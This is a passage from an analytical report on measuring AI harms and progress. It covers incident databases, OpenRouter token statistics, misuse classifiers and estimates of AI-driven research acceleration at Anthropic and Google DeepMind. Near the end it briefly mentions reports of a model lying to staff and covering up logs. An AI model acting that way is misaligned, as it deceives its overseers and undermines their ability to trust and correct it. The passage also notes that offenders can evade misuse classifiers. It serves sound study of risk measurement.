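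Harm per conversation therefore fell from 60% to 33%. But the number of conversations appears in both the harm and the exposure estimates, so it largely cancels out, leaving a weighted average of OpenAI's failure rates. No incident from either database affects the result. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rates to every company's chatbots, so if Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, improved more slowly than ChatGPT, the estimate would miss it.

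The paper allows for some uncertainty by simulating many possible values, assuming that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulations and rises in about 14%. The method counts only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, which results in weights of 58.6% on "mitigating," 9.8% on "escalating" and 31.6% on "unclassifiable."

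### How 2 became 10,014

This framework uses incident databases only to set a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than what people have already recorded. To find the minimum for the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID and estimate how many harmful events each matching entry described. It found 2 entries describing 2 events for 2024, and 12 entries describing between 10,014 and 110,025 events for 2025.

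Mengesha and colleagues attribute the jump to two entries, one about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms and one about an OpenAI statement. They don't give entry numbers, but the first is probably the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, from March 2025, which describes at least 10,000 chatbots that promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualization of minors. Its only source is a CyberScoop news article, *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, about research by the analysis company Graphika. Both the article and Graphika's *Character Flaws* use the 10,000 figure only for chatbots that their creators advertised as sexualized minors, although Graphika also found personas that encouraged self-harm.

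The number's meaning seems to have changed twice. The AIID's summary applied it to three kinds of harm at once, and the language model then counted chatbots as if they were conversations about self-harm.

The other entry is almost certainly Incident 1253, about OpenAI's disclosure in October 2025. Counting it as roughly 100,000 events would explain the upper figure of 110,025. But a news report stored in the AI Incident Database (2025) put the number of ChatGPT users possibly expressing suicidal thoughts at about 1.2 million a week, and a chatbot did not necessarily harm these people. In the terms of the question, someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is part of the *exposure*, and Mengesha and colleagues use the same disclosure to estimate exposure.

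If 10,000 of the 10,014 came from the Graphika entry, the rest of the minimum rose from 2 events to 14. Part of that rise comes from safety tests in which researchers deliberately provoked bad answers. The 10,014 is therefore not a valid minimum for this question. It had little effect on the classification because the main estimate was 4 million. But a plot of the AIID's numbers would have shown a 5,000-fold increase in harm because two organizations had published reports.

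Counting entries avoids such jumps, but it gives a disclosure about a million people the same weight as a report about one person. Another option is to measure each theme's share of coverage, as the OECD does in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts its monitor's reports into 14 themes. Shares correct for overall growth in AI news. But they have the same weakness as a topic's share of preprints, because cyberattacks could become more common and still lose share if coverage of child safety grew faster.

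### Speed and forecasts

Incident counts could still provide fast warnings if they picked up large changes promptly. Since 2021, the typical deepfake incident has been reported within a day, and about 98% have been reported within four months. For self-driving incidents, the average reporting delay is 170 days. Abraham and colleagues adjusted counts for recent months upward to allow for late reports, increasing the latest month's deepfake count up to fivefold.

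Rarity matters even more than delay. The AIID has averaged about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. If that rate doubled, a full year would bring about 14 incidents instead of 7, roughly enough to rule out chance. Deepfake incidents averaged 6.5 a month after March 2022, so a doubling would be about as clear after one month if incidents were independent, but they often come in clusters, so two or three months would be safer. A deepfake count could plausibly show a change promptly, but someone would then have to find out whether use, harm per use or reporting had changed.

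Forecasts of these counts have been much less useful. Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to predict the average number of deepfake incidents over the 12 months after September 2025:

| Method | How it treats the recent surge | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Expects a return toward the long-run average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| ARIMA | Expects a new, higher plateau | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
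| Prophet | Extends the upward trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The first and last intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. Averaging the three gives 9.3 but hides the disagreement. For self-driving cars, the forecast was 0.8 incidents in every month, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.5. This forecast is little more than the historical average, and the interval's lower limit is impossible. Even a perfect forecast of either series would only predict what gets recorded in the AIID, not how much harm AI causes.

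### Which incidents companies must report

Mandatory reporting would make *r* much easier to estimate, but few laws require it. The table combines the AI laws that Mengesha and colleagues found as of May 2026 with the two sets of rules for self-driving cars:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Not required |
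| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Individual reports: not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Similar to California | Individual reports: not required |
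| California's self-driving test rules | Companies testing on public roads | Every collision, and yearly mileage | Yes |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Specified makers and operators | Crashes with, for example, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a hospitalization | Yes |

"Users" here means organizations that deploy a system, not their customers. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting requirement anywhere else, and they note that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The EU's reports also go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. The California and New York laws cover the events that matter most for catastrophic risk, but those events should be very rare, so even a complete public list would probably be too short to show a trend.

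The rules for cars produce better statistics because they cover frequent, minor events and California also collects mileage. Abraham and colleagues want the EU to extend mandatory reporting to all types of AI incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. They also suggest legal protection for companies that voluntarily report near misses.

If a law raised the share of incidents that get reported from, say, 5% to 60%, its first effect would be a twelvefold increase in recorded incidents, even with no increase in harm. Analysts would then have to start a new series instead of extending the old one.

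## API usage and providers' misuse reports

Incident counts can't show whether AI is becoming more harmful without a measure of exposure, and the fastest measures of exposure come from billing records. Companies that build AI into their software usually reach a model through an *API* (application programming interface), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They pay for the text the model reads and writes by the *token*, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Sellers have to count tokens to bill customers, so the data exist within seconds of use.

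### Who can count usage

The company that runs a model can count every token the model processes. Google publishes occasional totals, and *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Google now processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago. But each company decides which products to include and when to publish.

Routing services publish more often. They let customers use many companies' models through a single API and can count whatever passes through it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) calls OpenRouter the leading service of this kind. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) analyzes 209 billion requests from the year ending in November 2026. They contained 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the year before. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, has used OpenRouter's request counts to measure how widely models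 have spread.

Surveys and payment records can include customers of any AI seller, but they don't count tokens. A manager can usually say whether a company uses AI, and a payments company such as Ramp can see what its clients spend on it, but neither knows how much work the models did.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) classified conversations by topic and purpose. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series that began in 2025, matches conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, similarly analyzed OpenRouter's records.

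| Dataset | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Over 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025 | The text of conversations; use outside OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter | 3.13 quadrillion tokens, December 2025 to November 2026 | Use outside OpenRouter |
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter's public pages, and companies' API use on Microsoft Azure | Chat apps; most direct sales by developers |
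| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About a million conversations from consumer accounts | API and business accounts; other companies' models |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Samples of Claude conversations, later including API use | Other companies' models |

Aubakirova and colleagues used records of when each request was made, which model answered and how long the text was. Their data on topics came from labels that OpenRouter's software gave to about 0.25% of requests, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. People planning a crime would presumably refuse to have their requests labelled. The software also read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt (a few hundred tokens), while requests from AI agents now average 86,200 tokens. Locations came from billing addresses, so a multinational company's use could all appear in one country.

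OpenRouter's total covers only part of global token use. A Chinese newspaper article, *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026), reported OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens for the last full week of November as the global total. Google said in October 2025 that it alone was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 300 trillion a week.

The article's headline figure was that Chinese models had processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones. That figure covered only the top nine models in OpenRouter's ranking, which accounted for 180 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens. If all the other tokens went to American models, the ratio would be 1.9.

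Counting only the top models distorts trends too. 宋 reported that American use dropped 27% in a week, from about 19.2 trillion tokens to 13.9 trillion. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, ninth the week before, had left the list, so its use was counted as zero regardless of the actual amount. Nemotron must have had at least 3.4 trillion tokens the week before to rank above GLM 5.3, which missed the list that week. Its exit therefore accounts for at least about two-thirds of the drop.

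### Models that people run themselves

The most serious gap is in open-weight models, because no API seller counts the tokens when people run them on rented or private chips. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, makes this objection to OpenRouter's finding that small models were losing share. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters can run on an ordinary computer, so their users have the least need for a routing service. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic could fall even while their total use rose.

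Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. This is good evidence that open-weight models became more popular with OpenRouter's customers, but weak evidence about private use. A company that buys its own chips and moves its work off OpenRouter lowers OpenRouter's token count without using AI any less. Download counts don't measure private use either, because one downloaded copy might handle a billion requests or none.

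Private use matters more for measuring misuse than for measuring most other things. Someone who expects a provider to monitor conversations has a reason to avoid it, so misuse is probably more common in the part of the market that nobody counts. Even when another company sells access to an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't see the conversations. OpenRouter's customers can choose among 131 companies that run models, and these companies may differ a great deal in how closely they monitor conversations.

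### Volume, price and spending

Spending is the number of paid tokens multiplied by their average price. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that customers used 79% more paid tokens in November 2026 than in October, while the average price fell 39%. Spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. These figures are consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09 and rounding explains the difference. Someone tracking only tokens would have seen rapid growth and missed the slowdown in spending growth.

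The article doesn't name its source. The data probably came from OpenRouter, perhaps through a reseller, because the two models the article mentions topped OpenRouter's ranking. But the article's numbers differ from OpenRouter's own. Two days later, EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported that in OpenRouter's latest four-week comparison, tokens rose 39% while spending was unchanged.

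The dates may explain much of this difference. OpenRouter's total, which includes free models, was 182 trillion tokens in the week of November 9, about 210 trillion the next week and about 250 trillion the week after. Moving the end of the comparison by two weeks over this period changes the final week's count by more than a third. "November" could therefore refer to quite different levels of usage in an article from the 26th and in a four-week comparison that ended earlier.

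OpenRouter's paid series excludes subscriptions, purchases directly from AI developers, free models, resellers and customers who connect through OpenRouter with their own API keys. If many customers switched from a monthly subscription to paying by the token through OpenRouter, the series would rise even if their total use stayed the same.

The 39% drop in the average price doesn't mean that sellers cut their prices by 39%. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day. Of these, 83% never changed, and the 129 cuts barely outnumbered the 123 increases. Customers had mostly shifted toward cheaper models. A simple example reproduces the November figures almost exactly:

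| | Price per million tokens | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model | $2.00 | 41 trillion tokens | 41 trillion tokens |
| Cheap model | $0.10 | 59 trillion tokens | 138 trillion tokens |
| Total spending | | $87.9 million | $95.8 million |
| Average price | | $0.88 | $0.54 |

Tokens rise 79%, the average price falls 39% and spending rises 9%, although neither model's price has changed. Actual price cuts may still have contributed, because overfeed.news counted a cut to a popular model the same as a cut to a rarely used one.

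Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index moves for the same reasons. It fell from 79 to 65 cents per million tokens in the week to November 21. Despite its name, it measures the average price per token, not total expenditure. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, mistakenly cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The doubling means that the average token cost twice as much, perhaps because customers chose better models. Total spending could have risen by much more than that, or fallen.

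According to figures from the consulting firm Bain in the same article, the cost per token halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens grew 450%. Spending therefore rose to an estimated 2.75 times its earlier level (5.5 × 0.5).

### The price of a given capability

For risk, the most relevant price is often the price of a fixed level of capability, because it determines who can afford to use a model for harm. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. But the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in their data, because customers kept moving to more capable models.

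In 2026 the average price finally fell, by 84% on OpenRouter between early January and late November, partly because open-weight models had become good enough for work that used to need an expensive closed model. An average price can stay flat while capability gets much cheaper, and it can fall because customers settle for less capable models. An analyst who wants the price of capability has to choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it each month.

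Price changes can also produce large jumps in a single model's usage. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two models from July 27 to August 14, daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, compared with 1.1-fold for a sister model at full price. Most of the market share the two models gained came from other developers. The 13.8-fold rise was therefore mainly a change in which models people used, and total exposure rose far less.

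OpenRouter also publishes a measure of how strongly overall usage responds to price. A value of 1 means a price cut leaves total spending unchanged, and higher values mean spending rises. The measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, through November 16. Companies were starting to use agents, so some of the early growth would have happened at any price, and the 5.5 almost certainly overstates the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues got values just above 1 by comparing companies that sold the same model at different prices from day to day. This method controls for the model's quality, but the values reflect customers switching sellers as well as using more.

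### A change in what counts as revenue

Spending figures can also change because their definition changes. In September 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was widely reported as $70 billion. Axios (2026) corrected this in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Sources told Axios that the figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

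If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and OpenAI receives $20 of it, OpenAI could reasonably report either number as revenue. The larger number is closer to what customers spend on its models, and the smaller one is closer to what OpenAI can spend itself. A chart that switched between the two measures could show revenue growing 40%, from $50 billion to $70 billion, or falling 29% in the other direction, even though customers bought the same amount of AI throughout. Comparing OpenAI's smaller figure with an Anthropic figure that counts the full customer payment would make OpenAI look weaker than it was.

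### More tokens for the same task

Another weakness of token counts as a measure of exposure is that the number of tokens per task can change. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers count these steps as output even if the user never sees them. A question that once took a 200-token answer might now take 5,000 tokens of reasoning as well, raising the count 26-fold for the same user and the same question.

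*Agents* have an even larger effect. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file, editing it and running a test, and at each step it usually sends the model its instructions and everything it has done so far. If it starts with *c* tokens and adds *d* more at every step, the total input after *n* steps is:

*n* · *c* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If a task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000, a 10-step task uses 95,000 input tokens and a 100-step task uses 5.45 million. That is about 57 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps, because the model processes all the earlier steps again at each new step.

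In OpenRouter's October data, input made up 99% of agents' tokens, and the average agent request was 24 times as long as a human one. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens, up from 19% a year earlier, but only 21% of requests and 54% of spending.

OpenRouter has to infer whether a person or an agent sent a request, so it scores each API key on seven signals, including how often requests use tools and how quickly they follow one another. Some keys it classifies as agents may have a person supervising every step, but the difference between the groups is large enough that misclassification is unlikely to explain it.

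Rereading also lowers the average price per token, because sellers can store text that a model has already processed and charge much less to use it again. On OpenRouter, new input costs nearly eight times as much as stored input, and output costs 28 times as much. In early January, agents' tokens cost more on average than people's ($1.00 against $0.82 per million), but by the week of November 9 they cost less ($0.12 against $0.41). The spread of agents can therefore raise volume and lower the average price even without new users or price cuts.

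The best unit for measuring API usage depends on the harm. For misuse, the number of active accounts is usually better than the number of tokens, because a criminal with an agent can use many more tokens but is still one person. For accidents that agents cause, the number of actions they take would be more relevant, which tool use roughly indicates. Request counts inflate less than token counts, but agents average 112 turns per conversation and people average 6, so request counts don't measure the number of tasks either.

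### What providers' threat reports count

Providers are in the best position to see misuse of closed models, and several publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. These reports mostly describe individual cases. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI released on October 8, after it banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

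Other reports use different units, such as networks, victims and targets, so their counts can't be added together. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Three months later, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had attacked about 30 targets and broken into a few. None of these reports includes the number of accounts or conversations searched.

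Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists. They are much weaker evidence of a trend, because the number of bans depends on three things:

*B* = *A* · *m* · *d*

Leaving out wrongful bans, the number of accounts banned for misuse equals the total number of accounts multiplied by the share that misuse the model and the share of those that the provider catches. If a provider hires more investigators and the share it catches rises from 10% to 20%, bans double with no change in misuse. Bans can also fall because criminals have learned to avoid detection or moved to open-weight models. One person who opens ten accounts in turn adds ten bans, and a stricter policy turns conduct that used to be allowed into violations.

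Providers could estimate *d* with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a provider's software found 200 abusive accounts, and investigators working separately found 50, including 10 that the software had also found, the software would have caught about a fifth of all abusive accounts, for a total of around 1,000. This works only if the two searches are independent. In practice, both are likely to find the careless offenders and miss the careful ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

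### Estimating misuse with an imperfect classifier

A provider could run every conversation through a *classifier*, a program that flags suspected misuse, instead of relying on bans. However, false alarms would far outnumber real cases.

A hypothetical provider has 10 million conversations, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are misuse. Its misuse classifier has a *sensitivity* of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of real misuse, and a *false-positive rate* of 0.1%, meaning that it mistakenly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 misuse conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

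If the provider knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. Let *f* be the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, *π* the prevalence of misuse, *s* the sensitivity and *u* the false-positive rate. Flags come from real misuse and from innocent conversations:

*f* = *s* · *π* + *u* · (1 − *π*)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

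*π* = (*f* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*)

In the example, *f* is 0.10099%, and the formula correctly returns 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. But it does so by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in *u* becomes an enormous error in *π*. The table shows what happens if the false-positive rate changes slightly and the provider goes on assuming that it is 0.1%:

| Actual false-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Estimated misuse cases |
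|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100% | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 100 |
| 0.110% | 99 | 11,000 | 11,099 | 1,111 |
| 0.098% | 99 | 9,800 | 9,899 | −102 |

A false-positive rate of 0.11% raises the number of flags by a tenth and the estimated number of misuse cases elevenfold, although the actual number is still 100. A slightly lower false-positive rate makes the estimate negative, which is easier to recognize as an error.

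An update to the classifier could easily cause a change this small, and so could a change in what innocent users do. If more security professionals start using a model to test their own networks, more harmless conversations will look like hacking. Agents could have the same effect, because a classifier has many more chances to find something suspicious in a 112-turn transcript than in a six-turn one.

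It is safer to have people review a random sample of the *flagged* conversations. If *v* is the share of reviewed flags that turn out to be real misuse, then:

*π* = *f* · *v* / *s*

When the false-positive rate rises to 0.11%, *f* goes up by a tenth, but *v* falls from 0.98% to 0.89%, and the two changes cancel out. Reviewing flagged conversations also takes far less work than reviewing random ones, because finding the 100 or so real cases needed for a reasonable estimate would take roughly 10,000 flagged conversations or 10 million random ones.

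Review can't measure a classifier's sensitivity, because the missed cases are in conversations that nobody reads. In the example, about 10 million unflagged conversations contain one missed case. Providers can test a classifier on planted examples of misuse, but real offenders may disguise their requests better than testers do. If offenders learned to evade the classifier and its sensitivity fell from 99% to 50%, total flags would drop by only half a percent. Reviewers would find half as many real cases as before, and a provider that still assumed 99% sensitivity would report that misuse had halved.

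The denominator can also mislead. If existing customers' agents tripled the number of conversations and the number of misuse cases stayed at 100, prevalence would fall by two-thirds with no reduction in harm. A provider's figure would therefore be much more useful if it came with the numbers of cases, conversations and accounts. To compare two months, the provider should also run the same version of the classifier on samples from both, which is possible only if its privacy rules let it keep the older conversations.

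## Figures from inside AI developers

Model providers have the best data on misuse. Developers have the best data on how much AI speeds up their own research, because they can test unreleased models and see who wrote and approved each piece of code. Ajeya Cotra and RAND's Sarma and colleagues both conclude that the most informative indicators of this speed-up are inside the companies.

### The case for looking inside

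A company can use a new model for its own research before selling it to anyone, so a research speed-up could be well under way while the public still sees older products. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Cotra described a company so far ahead that it could keep its best models to itself and release only products slightly better than its rivals'. This requires a large lead, because developers in a close race have to release strong models to win customers, and outsiders can then test those models.

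Cotra also argues that public benchmarks are weak evidence about real work, but they can still reveal a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models. Public scores can't show how much of an acceleration came from AI doing the research.

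Cotra thinks the best evidence of that is productivity inside the companies. If researchers there are making discoveries faster than before, that is a very clear signal, but Cotra admits it comes very late. It is hard to find an indicator that is both early enough to act on and convincing to skeptics.

The last premise comes from Sarma and colleagues, who think companies are best placed to measure all this. But a company can have the data without knowing what they mean. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it. The argument is therefore a better reason to see the companies' data than to trust their conclusions.

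### Who writes and reviews the code

Companies readily publish the share of their code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives Google's share as 25% in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% after that, with human developers reviewing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

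The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. For example, some totals might include scripts that a researcher runs once and deletes, and others might not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of code within the company, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose coding takes up 30 hours of a 100-hour research project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes 73 hours, so it goes 1.37 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 70 hours.

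Cotra would rather know what fraction of *pull requests* AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which someone normally has to approve. If people must approve every change, work can go only as fast as they can read. If AI mostly wrote 90% of a company's changes but mostly reviewed only 10%, the headline figure would be 90% and Cotra's would be at most 10%. Cotra's measure still counts a one-line fix the same as a new training method. It also rises if a company becomes less careful about review, although outsiders would want to know that too.

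### Internal test scores on a fixed calendar

Cotra suggests that developers publish their highest internal scores every three months. Failing that, Cotra would accept scores published at release if the company also guaranteed that its internal models were never far ahead of its public ones.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what internal scores add. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, from released models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Scores from unreleased models showed that the faster progress had continued, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

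The benefit would be larger if a company held its models back for longer. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by 68% in three months, so a quarterly figure could fall behind by roughly that much. A score that a company publishes only at release could fall behind by any amount.

Benchmark scores are also the easiest of these figures to get, because companies don't treat them as sensitive. But Cotra doubts they could justify an alarm by themselves, since a model could score perfectly on today's tests without being a threat to the world. Bot Mutiny reports, citing METR's assessment, that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

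### Decisions left to AI

Cotra also wants to track how much high-level authority companies give their models in practice. Anthropic describes three levels of responsibility that its employees move through as they gain experience. They first carry out tasks that someone else specified, then design their own approach to a goal, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. A company could report what share of the work at each level it leaves to AI.

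Anthropic has published a chart of the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the chart's trends and projected that AI able to replace the company's human researchers would arrive in late 2027. When they instead extended staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest a simpler trigger. They say planners should reconsider any assumption that transformative AI is far away if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

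There is no standard way to count research tasks, and choosing a training method could be counted as one decision or a hundred. How much a company delegates also depends on its caution. One developer might let a model start large experiments by itself, while another with an equally good model requires a person's approval. People still seem to do the top-level work. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

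### Randomized trials of productivity

Figures on code and delegation describe how much a company uses AI, but a randomized trial can measure how much time AI saves. For its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. This let METR compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

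The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. People who had taken part in the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, since the intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

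The trial's main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they might have to. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

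Withholding tasks from the trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 50 tasks and doesn't change the time for another 50 of the same length, so the true saving is 25%. If programmers withhold 30 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only 14%. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025, but that the trial was poor evidence of how much.

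Cotra would like companies to run trials of new internal AI tools, comparing teams that get a tool early with teams that get it later. Nobody would have to give up a tool they already relied on. But the teams share code and ideas, so the later group might benefit from the tool before receiving it. Such a trial would also measure researchers' labor, not overall progress. Under the simple model in which labor and computing power count equally, doubling effective labor would raise research output by only 41%.

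Staff surveys are cheaper and much less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge their speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff now informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this is close to the rough figure of 10 inferred from METR's results, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because the programmers in the first trial so badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

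### Different findings at Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's findings are the hardest to reconcile with using AI's share of code as a measure of acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

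The other 12% of changes may be the closest published figure to the one Cotra wants, although people may still have reviewed them. The 12% is weak evidence about speed. If all changes used to take equal amounts of human time and AI reduced that time to zero for 12% of them, staff could handle 1.14 times as many changes. If AI also halved the human time on the remaining 88%, they could handle 2.27 times as many. The evidence against acceleration at DeepMind therefore comes from the steady index rather than the 88%.

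About six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

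Both statements could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind's progress might, for example, have slowed to 70% of its old pace without AI. If AI also made the lab 1.43 times as productive, progress would continue at about the old pace, and the index would show no acceleration even though AI was a major factor. Conditions may also have changed between the report and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no number or comparison, so the remark is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the index.

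The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland and colleagues belong to, estimated in November that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level. The group derived this figure from METR's results rather than measuring it separately. It took AI's 80% share of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3.

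| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's capability index | Pace of progress against the lab's own past | Steady |
| DeepMind's code changes | Share that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
| Kavukcuoglu's remark | One executive's judgment of AI's contribution | "Major factor," no number |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Pace since October 2025 against the previous 19 months | About 2 times |
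| AI Futures Project | The part of Anthropic's faster pace due to AI | 1.7 times |

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. The two companies may really be progressing differently, but they use different indexes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the measurements.

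### Who gets to see the figures

CSET found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on it. Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, because a company that reports alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. They want developers to adopt standard measures together, through voluntary commitments or a government-organized arrangement.

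Companies have several reasons to keep these figures private. Cotra points out that a developer invites competitors to copy it if it reveals that it is finding better methods unusually fast, and may lose investors if it reveals slow progress. Reports that a model lied to staff and covered up the logs would be embarrassing. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. People who worry about rapid progress should take that reason seriously, but it applies much more to the details of a method than to a single number for the pace of research.

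Cotra still prefers publication. Because researchers don't yet know which indicators matter most, many people need to examine and debate the data. An agency with 10 or even 50 people working on this might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade anyone to listen. Cotra compares an alarm about AI to the one about COVID, which needed attention from the whole of society. It would help if a prominent skeptic could look at the figures and publicly change their mind. Leaks are a poor substitute because policymakers in Washington or London can't justify costly decisions with rumors from parties in San Francisco.

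*Pooling* would have companies send their figures to a third party, which would publish only an industry average. Cotra doubts that this would keep the figures anonymous, because there are so few frontier developers. With three companies in the pool, any two that shared their figures with each other could work out the third's. An average also hides the leader. If one company had doubled its pace and two had not changed theirs, the average speedup would be 1.33×.

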